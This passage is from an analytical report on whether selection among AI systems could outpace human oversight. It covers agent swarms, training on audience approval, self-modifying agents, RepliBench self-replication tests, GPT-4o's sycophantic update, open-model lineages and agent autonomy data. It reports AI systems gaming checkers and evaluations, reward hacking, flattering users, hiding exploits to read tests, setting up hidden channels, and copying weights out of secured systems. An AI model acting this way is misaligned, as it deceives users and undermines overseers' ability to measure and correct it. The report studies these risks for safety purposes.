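Evolution isn't needed to explain how the first agent discovered the flaw. tbreak reports that independent runs produced the same split between cheats, converts and whistleblowers, which suggests that fresh agents can find such a flaw whenever the task rewards it. Running the agents with the same checker but without the library or messages would show how many of the 14 cheats depended on copying.

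The researchers recommend giving agents communication channels that people can monitor, along with rules and graduated sanctions. The Indian Express quotes their warning that agents without legitimate channels will set up hidden ones. The swarm experiment alone can't establish that claim, because all its agents had open channels. The researchers also cite incidents in which OpenAI's agents improvised their own channels.

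### Models trained to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a language model to please an audience makes it less honest. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. All were based on real products, people and events, so a reviewer could compare each message with its source.

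For each task, a model wrote two messages for each of 1,024 items. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini and each given a written biography, chose the message they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second version, which they called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of both messages. They compared each trained model with its untrained version on another 1,024 items and used GPT-4o to identify harmful messages.

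The table gives the results for text feedback. A gain of five points means the trained model won 55 per cent of its contests against the untrained one.

| Task and type of harm | Qwen: gain in points | Qwen: harmful messages | Llama: gain in points | Llama: harmful messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
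| Elections: populist rhetoric | 3.0 | 26.7% → 29.9% | 4.9 | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 7.5 | 1.6% → 1.9% | 2.4 | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten harm rates rose, but some of the increases were tiny. The 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing in El and Zou's abstract is for Llama's sales pitches and amounts to about three more misleading pitches out of 1,024. The increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 posts to 49, is much harder to dismiss as noise.

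The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with simple demographic profiles, populist rhetoric still rose by an average of 19 per cent and misrepresentation by 18 per cent. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by about 6 per cent.

Real people also preferred the trained model's writing, choosing it in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons of Llama's product descriptions, close to its result with the simulated audience. However, they judged which description made them more likely to buy the product without having to buy or use it. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know enough to penalise invented facts, which could weaken the effect.

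El and Zou selected between the messages in each pair, keeping the winner and discarding the loser. But they trained each model once and did not let models compete to leave more descendants. The models' behaviour therefore changed through optimisation, as they were trained on the selected examples.

The false claims probably contributed little to the models' success. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain defeat into a certain win, Llama's 0.3-point increase in misrepresentation could explain only 0.3 points of its 5.9-point gain. For Qwen's social media posts, the extra disinformation could explain at most 3.1 of the 7.5 points. The rest of the gain must have come from something else, such as a livelier style. Much of the misbehaviour may have increased because it accompanied features that the audience liked, and a developer might be able to remove it without losing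 most of the gain.

Training against a detector is a risky way to remove it, because the model may learn concealment instead, as in Baker and colleagues' experiment.

Providers can also refuse to train a model for certain purposes. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on election content through OpenAI's service, the company's safeguards rejected the job. El and Zou found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement. This kind of control works only when a provider hosts the model.

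### Agents that rewrite their own code

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe an experiment much closer to breeding. They started with one coding agent, a fixed language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each iteration, their system chose a parent from an archive of agents. The parent analyzed its own test results, proposed an improvement and wrote it into a copy of its code. The new agent joined the archive if it worked and could still edit code.

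Agents with higher scores were more likely to become parents, while agents that already had many offspring were less likely to be chosen again. Every agent in the archive kept some chance of reproducing, so a weak agent could still lead to a better one.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a sample of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20 per cent for the original agent. SWE-bench is a test based on real software projects. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

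Two comparisons showed that both inheritance and selection mattered. In the first, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements never helped the system make further improvements, and progress soon slowed. In the second, the system kept no archive and always built on the latest working version, so one bad change held back every later version. The lineage of the best agent on SWE-bench included two versions that scored lower than their parents. Unlike the variants in Lo and Zhao's speed model, these changes did not always move towards the target, but the archive let the system recover from bad ones.

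The agents inherited their improvements through code, and these improvements did not depend on a particular set of model weights. When Zhang and colleagues ran the agents on a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19 per cent and the best agent scored 59.5 per cent. A company that replaced an agent's underlying model could therefore leave many inherited habits in place.

The developers wanted most of the changes, such as more precise file editing. Zhang and colleagues kept the agents in sandboxes, recorded every change and deployed none of the agents. They found no evidence of malicious behaviour. But in a separate trial aimed at reducing hallucination, one lineage raised its score by gaming the evaluation. So selection under human control can favour an unwanted trait in practice as well as in Harris's model.

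In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result with AIDE², a system built by Weco AI. Over eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites of an agent that improves other programs. It tested each working version on a fixed budget and kept a rewrite only if it beat the best previous score. The agents could see one set of scores while they worked, but AIDE² selected them by their results on hidden data.

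AIDE² accepted seven rewrites, and the agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites, so the pace of improvement varied considerably.

The researchers also tested for reward hacking, a form of specification gaming in which an agent raises its measured score without achieving the intended result. They asked agents to speed up small pieces of code, then checked whether the speedups persisted inside complete training programs. The original agent hacked the reward in 21 of 38 test cases (55 per cent), and the final agent did so in 12 (32 per cent). The human-designed agent's rate was 39 per cent.

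Nobody had selected agents for less reward hacking or used the test tasks in selection. One possible cause is that selection on hidden scores favoured agents whose solutions worked on unfamiliar data. The final agent's prompts included a reminder that its score would depend on hidden data. But Srikanth and colleagues could not say which rewrites caused the reduction, and they measured it in only one lineage.

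The result counts against the idea that competition between AI systems must produce more cheating. It fits Lo and Zhao's model of faster search if AIDE²'s hidden tests rewarded real performance more reliably than its visible tests did.

The final agent had also inherited a rule meant to stop it from choosing solutions that scored high by luck. When the researchers replayed the rule on later tests, they found that it had never changed the agent's choice. The rule had been passed down alongside changes that did help, so its presence in the winning version was not evidence that it contributed to the agent's success.

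Another inherited change repaired a scoring program that crashed whenever one test case failed. The repair was useful, but it also showed that a rewrite could affect the evaluation. A different rewrite might have inflated the score, so keeping data hidden may not be enough to protect an evaluation from the agents being tested.

The researchers then tested whether a self-improved agent was better at producing further improvements. They let the agent from step 47 and the human-designed agent each direct three runs of 50 steps. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, too close to show a difference. The experiment therefore demonstrates repeated improvement, but it doesn't show that earlier improvements speed up later ones.

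Other systems automate more of the process that produces new variants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides evolution by measuring how productive a whole branch of descendants is. This resembles Harris's point that a lineage's long-run success can differ from the success of its current member. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), newer systems such as Hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. People can still control such a system through its test and computing power, but they have less control over how new variants arise.

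### Tests of self-replication

An AI system that could copy itself would be harder to stop, because refusing to make more copies would no longer end its lineage. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a set of tests called *RepliBench* to measure the skills that self-copying requires.

The 86 tasks fall into 20 families and cover four broad abilities: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of a secured system, installing the copy on other computers and keeping it running there. AISI counted a pass if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. In one set of results, it reported that the best model passed more than half the time on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of nine. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on only 6.7 per cent of single attempts will pass half the time. That success rate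 may be enough for a system that can retry freely, but repeated failures would give defenders more chances to notice it.

In AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success rates on the self-replication tests had risen from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI cautioned that this improvement was limited to controlled, simplified environments. It considered models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to get and keep access to computing resources. It also had no evidence that models had tried to replicate spontaneously.

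Success rates on separate tasks can greatly overstate a system's chance of completing the whole process. A system with a 60 per cent chance of passing each of four independent stages would complete all four 13 per cent of the time, so it would need about eight full attempts, on average, to produce one working copy.

These tests measure an ability and do not track a population over time, so they provide no evidence of selection. The improvement in scores did not require a self-replicating lineage and seems most likely to come from training, as developers build models that are better at programming and using computers.

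AISI's caution about real conditions also applies to the models it had tested by then. *Import AI 467* (Clark, August 2026) reported that university and industry researchers had built a prototype computer virus that used AI models to spread and keep itself running.

### The four questions and deployment

None of the experiments meets all four conditions for selection outpacing oversight of a deployed system, although the swarm comes close in some respects.

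| Experiment and trait | Heritable? | Did its carriers spread because of it? | Against the developers' wishes? | Faster than correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's swarm: false proofs | Yes, through shared files | Probably among techniques, but not among agents | Yes, the instructions forbade them | Yes, but nobody was monitoring the run |
| El and Zou: misleading messages | Yes, through training | At most partly | Yes, the models' instructions required truthfulness | Not tested |
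| Darwin Gödel Machine: coding skill | Yes, through code | Yes | No | Does not apply |
| AIDE²: reduced reward hacking | Apparently, through code | Not established | No | Does not apply |
| AISI's tests: ability to self-replicate | Exact copies would keep it | No population to measure | Depends on the developer | Not tested |

The swarm would have been a much stronger case if success had determined which agents were copied. An operator could, for example, have created the next 100 agents in proportion to the number of problems each current agent was credited with solving, and let them inherit their predecessors' notes. If the 14 cheats produced all 34 false proofs and none of the 37 honest ones, their descendants would make up 48 per cent of the new population. The cheats would average about 2.4 credited solutions each, more than five times the other agents' average of about 0.4.

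The agent that discovered the flaw saved it in its memory for future runs, so one condition necessary for selection was already present. If operators reuse such notes without reading them, a shortcut can carry over into later runs. A company could prevent this by starting each run with empty notes, but agents would lose useful lessons too.

Deployment could also add oversight that the experiment lacked. A person who saw the first honest complaint might have paused the run, repaired the checker and reopened the problems. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with someone watching the complaints channel and able to intervene to find out whether that would be fast enough.

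The self-modification experiments suggest how quickly people might have to respond. AIDE² proposed a rewrite about every two hours and accepted nearly one a day on average. If a company automatically deployed each accepted version, dozens of generations could pass between monthly safety reviews. But the company would decide when to release each version, and it could require a review first.

What happens in one group of agents may also happen at other companies, even if nothing spreads between them. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson warns that misbehaviour can be correlated across instances. Agents at companies that use the same model might therefore discover the same shortcut within days of each other, and removing it from one company's shared notes would not stop it at the others.

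## Which AI systems users and developers choose to copy

Outside the laboratory, people reward AI systems by using them, paying for them or rating their answers, and developers decide what to keep partly on that basis. If users reward a behavior that developers don't want, it could spread without anyone choosing it. The best-documented case is GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in May 2024 and updated repeatedly over the following year.

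### The flattering update of April 2025

Researchers call a model's excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who judge them, so that their answers look preferable without being better. Sycophancy is therefore a kind of specification gaming in which the test is a person's approval.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, staff had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Model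 Release Notes* record the reversal on April 29 and list no later return of the withdrawn version.

OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

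A small change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings count for 10 per cent of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.76 to 0.63. If they count for 40 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64. The flattering answer takes the lead once ratings count for more than about 29 per cent, even though the main signal still scores the frank one higher.

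Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and did not name sycophancy. None of OpenAI's required pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Managers chose to rely on the users' approval over the testers' impressions.

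Training on users' ratings optimised a single model. The launch decision was a form of selection, but OpenAI made it and chose between only two versions. Users influenced both steps without knowing it, much like the farmers in Darwin's account of unconscious selection.

OpenAI could act faster when it already had a relevant measurement. In June 2025, it withdrew a new version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. OpenAI had intended that version only to improve answer length. After the April episode, the company added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said behaviour problems could now block a release.

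Evaluating a model for one habit may miss a similar one. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teaser-style phrases such as "You'll never believe…". OpenAI did not explain in the release notes how the model acquired them. Training that rewards continued conversation could produce both flattery and teasers. By the test set out earlier, a habit that new models keep developing under the same goal would point to optimisation rather than inheritance.

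### Whether people prefer to be flattered

OpenAI's A/B test could not show why users liked the April update, because the update changed many things at once. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied flattery more directly in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*.

They first measured how common it was by giving 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged every writer to be at fault, but the models cleared the writer in 51 per cent of cases on average. In one example The Decoder reports, a visitor had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. The top answer on Reddit explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the visitor's intention to clean up.

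The GPT-4o version in this comparison dated from November 2024, five months before the flattering update. The other models came from several companies. So the withdrawn version seems to have been an extreme case of a widespread tendency to flatter users, which continued after the withdrawal.

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people each read one of four disputes and an AI response that either supported the writer or agreed with Reddit's verdict. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a flattering or an unflattering version. The table shows how the flattering version changed average ratings relative to the other version.

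| Measure | Reading a response | Live conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the model again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |
| Trust in the model's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the model's morality | +6% | +9% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

In the version later published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 participants and find that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did.

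These results support the idea that flattery can give a model an advantage, but they do not measure that advantage. Participants said how likely they were to return, but nobody checked whether they did. The 13 per cent gain in the live experiment was about 0.6 of a point on a seven-point scale, which we can't convert into a retention rate.

The live experiment also made a stark comparison, because Cheng and colleagues instructed the unflattering chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may have disliked being condemned more than they liked being flattered, and a balanced chatbot might have done as well as the flattering one. A single conversation is also too short to show the consequences of bad advice. Someone who follows it and loses a friend might trust the chatbot less a month later.

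The participants' comments are more worrying for oversight, because they described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the other one. A customer who mistakes flattery for impartial advice has no reason to complain or switch to a franker product. In El and Zou's experiments, too, training on an audience's preferences usually increased misleading content, although this content probably explained little of the models' success.

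### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Willison (2025) quotes the company's notice that it would retire eight models and open users' old conversations in the closest GPT-5 equivalent. Many users protested, mainly about the loss of GPT-4o.

The next day, OpenAI promised in an announcement, which Willison also reproduces, that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, and said it would watch usage to decide how long to offer older models. Thurrott's *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls* reported that the model had reappeared over the weekend behind a "show legacy models" setting. On August 12, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announced that all paying users would again see it in the menu by default. OpenAI took about as long to bring back GPT-4o as it had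 to withdraw the flattering version in April.

The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored was not the one it withdrew in April, so its return does not show that users brought back the most flattering version. OpenAI (2026) later said it restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

On August 15, 2025, OpenAI tried to make GPT-5 warmer without making it more flattering. It added small acknowledgements such as "Good question" to the default personality and reported that its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised a personality that was warmer but "not as annoying (to most users)" as GPT-4o's, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models*. Nobody outside the company could repeat the tests, and the line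 between warmth and flattery is partly a matter of judgement.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after announcing the decision on January 29. Business and education customers could use the model inside custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers could still use it through OpenAI's API, so its retirement from ChatGPT did not end all copying.

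OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o by saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. This figure understates the model's appeal among people who could choose it, because it also counts free users, who could not. If one user in 20 paid for ChatGPT, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of paying users. ChatGPT also defaulted to a newer model, and many people never change a default. Still, the attachment some users felt to GPT-4o did not prevent OpenAI from retiring it.

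A comparison with other models makes the role of warmth less clear. On August 12, OpenAI also brought back o3 and GPT-4.1, neither of which had GPT-4o's reputation for pleasing people, through a setting for additional models. GPT-4o returned sooner and more prominently, which suggests that the protests helped it, but it didn't stay longer. GPT-4.1 left ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, and OpenAI scheduled o3's retirement for August 26, 2026, more than six months later.

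### The four questions applied to GPT-4o

The April update and the August restoration are different cases and need separate answers.

| Question | Flattery in the April update | GPT-4o's style after the August protest |
|---|---|---|
| Is the trait heritable? | Yes, in exact copies; OpenAI then returned to an earlier version | Yes, in exact copies; OpenAI also designed later models to be warmer |
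| Did its carriers spread because of it? | Partly, because approval influenced training and the launch, but OpenAI gave the update to everyone at once | Partly, because some users wanted the style and others had work that relied on the model |
| Did it spread against the developers' wishes? | Yes, OpenAI's written rules discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI removed the update | No, OpenAI decided to restore the model |
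| Did it spread faster than people corrected it? | It reached all users before the correction, but not by outcompeting other versions | Does not apply |

The April update clearly went against OpenAI's wishes. The company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, had discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days even though users had appeared to like it. It was still a real failure of oversight, because one company's mistake reached a service that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used each week.

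The update is weak evidence that selection was the cause. OpenAI replaced the old model for everyone and reversed the change within days, so the update did not spread by winning users from other versions over several rounds of copying. The flattery came from optimisation on a badly weighted reward, and it reached so many users because the company chose to release the update. The only evidence for selection is the A/B test, where users' approval helped one version beat another.

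In August, users' preferences kept GPT-4o in use, which counts towards its fitness. But OpenAI knew what users liked about the model and agreed to provide it, so this was product iteration. The company says the feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Designers deliberately carried the trait users liked into these models, and the Price equation would count their changes as transmission.

Suppose nobody had noticed the flattery in April, and OpenAI had built its next five versions from the most popular candidates, each a little more flattering than the last. Users' approval would then have repeatedly selected for a trait that the company's own rules discouraged. The A/B test could have led to this because it measured approval but not sycophancy.

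### Family trees of open models

Open models are better for studying selection over several generations, because thousands of developers choose which models to build on and no company can replace every copy. Laufer and colleagues' study of Hugging Face gives the largest public record of these choices.

The researchers used the site's programming interface to collect the labels that name an adapted model's parent, then reconstructed the family trees from those labels. They linked each parent to its children, including fine-tuned models, adapters, merged models and compressed copies. When comparing relatives, they kept only the fine-tuned models, so that each child had one parent. Some trees were nearly 40 generations deep.

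They then looked at cases where a child differed from its parent and asked whether the changes mostly went one way.

| Trait | Usual direction of change | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | From restrictive or commercial terms to permissive or "copyleft" terms, which require people to share adaptations on similar conditions | Changed in 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs; one ordering of 20 licences fits 84% of the changes |
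| Language | From many languages to a few, especially English | Large fall in the number of languages listed |
| Documentation | From long descriptions to short, often automatic ones | Child's description about half as long as its parent's |
| Task | From basic processing of text or sound, through translation and text generation, to classification | Changed in 23% of pairs; one ordering fits 95% of the changes |

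Laufer and colleagues interpret these trends as responses to pressures from the market or developers' habits. Demand for English-language products could explain the drift towards English, for example. But as with the licences, a drift between parents and children is evidence of selection only if some kinds of parent also have more children than others.

Developers' choice of which models to adapt and the changes they then make can have opposite effects on how common a trait is. Suppose half of 100 models have good documentation, and developers make three adapted versions of each documented model but only one of each undocumented model. If every new model kept its parent's documentation, the documented share would rise from 50 to 75 per cent. But if developers drop the documentation from 60 per cent of the versions adapted from documented models, only 60 of the 200 new models have any, and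 the share falls to 30 per cent although selection strongly favoured documentation.

There is a hint of this in the real data. Models with no known relatives lack a description far more often than models that belong to a family, which may be because developers prefer to build on documented models. However, developers usually record a model's parent in its description, so an undocumented model is also more likely to appear to have no relatives.

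Software tools may account for much of the change in documentation. About 30 per cent of adapted models have descriptions with phrases such as "automatically generated". Laufer and colleagues found these phrases in the descriptions of fine-tuned models and adapters but not of merged or compressed models, and suggest that fine-tuning programs add them. If so, one default setting in a popular program could shorten thousands of descriptions even if nobody preferred short ones. Changes to Hugging Face's own forms could have similar effects.

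The licences are more relevant to control. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on an adapted version to include the same agreement, which forbids some uses, such as sexual chatbots. Developers often relabel adapted versions with the Apache or MIT licence, neither of which contains these restrictions. The original terms may still legally apply, but people who download the adapted model may never see them. A change can therefore spread through a lineage without any selection and against the original developer's written terms.

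Laufer and colleagues studied models' labels and descriptions and did not test for behaviours such as deception or resistance to shutdown. Their family trees therefore cannot show whether developers prefer models that behave dangerously. Researchers could test this by measuring how parent models behave and then counting the models derived from each one, preferably comparing parents of the same age, size and ability.

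### Personas that users pass on

Prompts can spread with even less control than open models, since copying one takes a few seconds. In 2025, Adele Lopez described a possible example in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. She collected public posts by people whose chatbots had taken on similar mystical personas, which often talked about spirals and awakening. Some users, encouraged by their chatbots, published prompts meant to bring out the same persona in other people's chatbots. Most of her cases involved GPT-4o and began in the spring of 2025.

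If her account is right, this has some features of the ecosystem scenario. People can edit a prompt, other users can copy it, and no company decides which wording spreads. The persona can spread this way without understanding or wanting anything, just as a chain letter can spread because it includes a request to send it on.

The evidence is weak, however. Lopez found her cases by looking for them, so we can learn little from her collection about how common they were. It also leaves out prompts that nobody copied, so she couldn't compare successful wording with unsuccessful wording. The personas may resemble one another because many users were talking to the same model, which tended to answer certain questions in the same mystical style. Users may also have copied the ideas from one another's posts and then asked their chatbots to role-play them.

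Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the published prompts to some new accounts and rewritten prompts of the same length and topic to others, then comparing how often the persona appeared. They could then track which prompts other people reposted. GPT-4o's retirement is another test. After February 2026, the persona should have become rare among ChatGPT users if it depended on that model, but continued on later models if the prompts produced it.

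Even clear evidence that the prompts were spreading would not show whether people had lost control. People would still be doing all the copying, and Boudry would probably count them as breeders. OpenAI could also change how its models respond to the prompts, though it could not delete the prompts from other websites or people's files.

### What outsiders cannot see

Most evidence about closed models starts when a company releases one, after much of the selection has already taken place. OpenAI, for example, tests many small adjustments separately, combines some of them into a candidate model and tries it on a few users, so outsiders see only the version that passed.

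Without records of the rejected candidates, it is hard to tell whether a trait helped a system get released or was there by luck. Suppose a company tries 20 candidates, five of them flattering, and releases a flattering one. A random pick would have had the same result a quarter of the time, and an outsider who knows only that the released version flatters people cannot rule out chance. A full list of candidates, with their scores for approval and flattery, would show whether the flattering ones tended to get higher approval.

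Market share has a similar problem, because people choose a product for its price, speed and ability as well as its manner. A company can also change what users receive without giving them a choice. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened how long GPT-5.2 reasoned at its standard setting because users seemed to prefer faster answers. The same update mistakenly reduced a setting for longer reasoning, which OpenAI restored on February 4, more than three weeks later. No one could have told from usage figures for those weeks which change the company intended.

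A company's intentions usually become public only if the company explains them. In its first account of the April update, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. In its second, on May 2, it disclosed the new reward signal, the lack of a sycophancy test and the testers' doubts before launch. Without the second account, outsiders could not have distinguished an accident from a plan to make ChatGPT more addictive, and they still have to take OpenAI's word for much of it.

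Sometimes the developer cannot fully describe the trait either. In August 2024, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o because experiments and feedback showed that ChatGPT users tended to prefer it. OpenAI wrote in the release notes that it would like to tell users exactly how the new answers differed, but that doing so was still a research problem.

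## How independently deployed agents work and how much people check

A chatbot's flattery appears in front of the user, but an AI agent may take hundreds of steps before a person sees any result. How fast people can correct an agent's unwanted habit therefore depends on how long agents work alone and how much of that work people inspect. Researchers have measured both, mostly in programming. Their figures are relevant to the last of the four questions, whether a trait spreads faster than people correct it. They can't answer the other three because the studies did not follow a particular habit from one generation of agents to the next.

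### The length of task an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI, publishes the best-known measure of what agents could do alone, the 50 per cent time horizon. This is the time a human expert needs for a task that METR predicts a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

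According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. If h is the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

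where β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. For an 80 per cent chance of success, (t/h)^β has to equal 0.25. If β is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon is therefore 80 per cent reliable only on tasks that take a person three hours.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a 12-hour task may take an agent an hour or two. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because a program has to be able to score them. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks involve no other agents and rarely penalize mistakes, and that METR timed too few people, who were not typical programmers. A long horizon shows that a model could do a large, well-defined job without help, but not whether anyone lets it.

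Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces the rise in AI models' time horizons from about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and one of its researchers called the measurement "extremely noisy". The method is steadier at shorter lengths. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks, most of the new values fell within the old margins of error.

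In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above that. A model's horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that it completes half the time. To estimate it, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes, but only five of the 228 in its collection take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. A model with an even chance on each of those five would complete four or five of them 19 per cent of the time, and none or one just as often. Repeated runs help less than one might expect, because a model often passes or fails a given task every time.

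In June 2026, tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed that specification gaming, one of the traits at issue in the debate about selection, also makes it harder to measure how capable AI systems are. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its interim submissions to reveal the tests that would judge its work. Depending on how it treated such attempts, METR put the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, and it considered neither figure reliable.

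METR published new measurements on November 20, 2026, using longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying an account by MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

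### How long people let agents run

People give agents much less freedom than these horizons would allow. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how customers used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and how other companies' agents used its models. The data are Anthropic's own, and Claude did most of the classifying.

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, but the longest turns grew quickly. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026, one in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes, though that figure later fell slightly. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' trust, their choice of tasks and improvements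 to the product all played a part.

People who had used Claude Code more supervised it differently:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent acts without asking for approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for trouble. That is plausible, but some of the difference between new and experienced users could arise because people who approve everything automatically are more likely to keep using the product. Suppose 20 per cent of new users do this, and they are three times as likely as the others to reach 750 sessions. They would then make up 43 per cent of users who reach 750 sessions, even if nobody had changed their habits.

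Interruptions are also a poor measure of how much misbehaviour users catch. In Anthropic's sample, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases, and because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much in 17 per cent. Experienced users may interrupt more often simply because they set harder tasks. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, so staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct.

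The wider sample covered 998,481 actions by agents that outside developers had built. About 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000 actions, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex. Anthropic treats the figures for human involvement as upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected a person in the record when nobody was steering the agent. However, a customer might review the finished work where Anthropic could not see it.

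These figures stop in early 2026. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026 reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. At that level of use, few people could inspect each step closely, so users have to do much of their checking after the work is done.

### Code review under a productivity target

Programmers normally submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before anyone merges it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this process at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company supplied records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 but took no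 part in the analysis.

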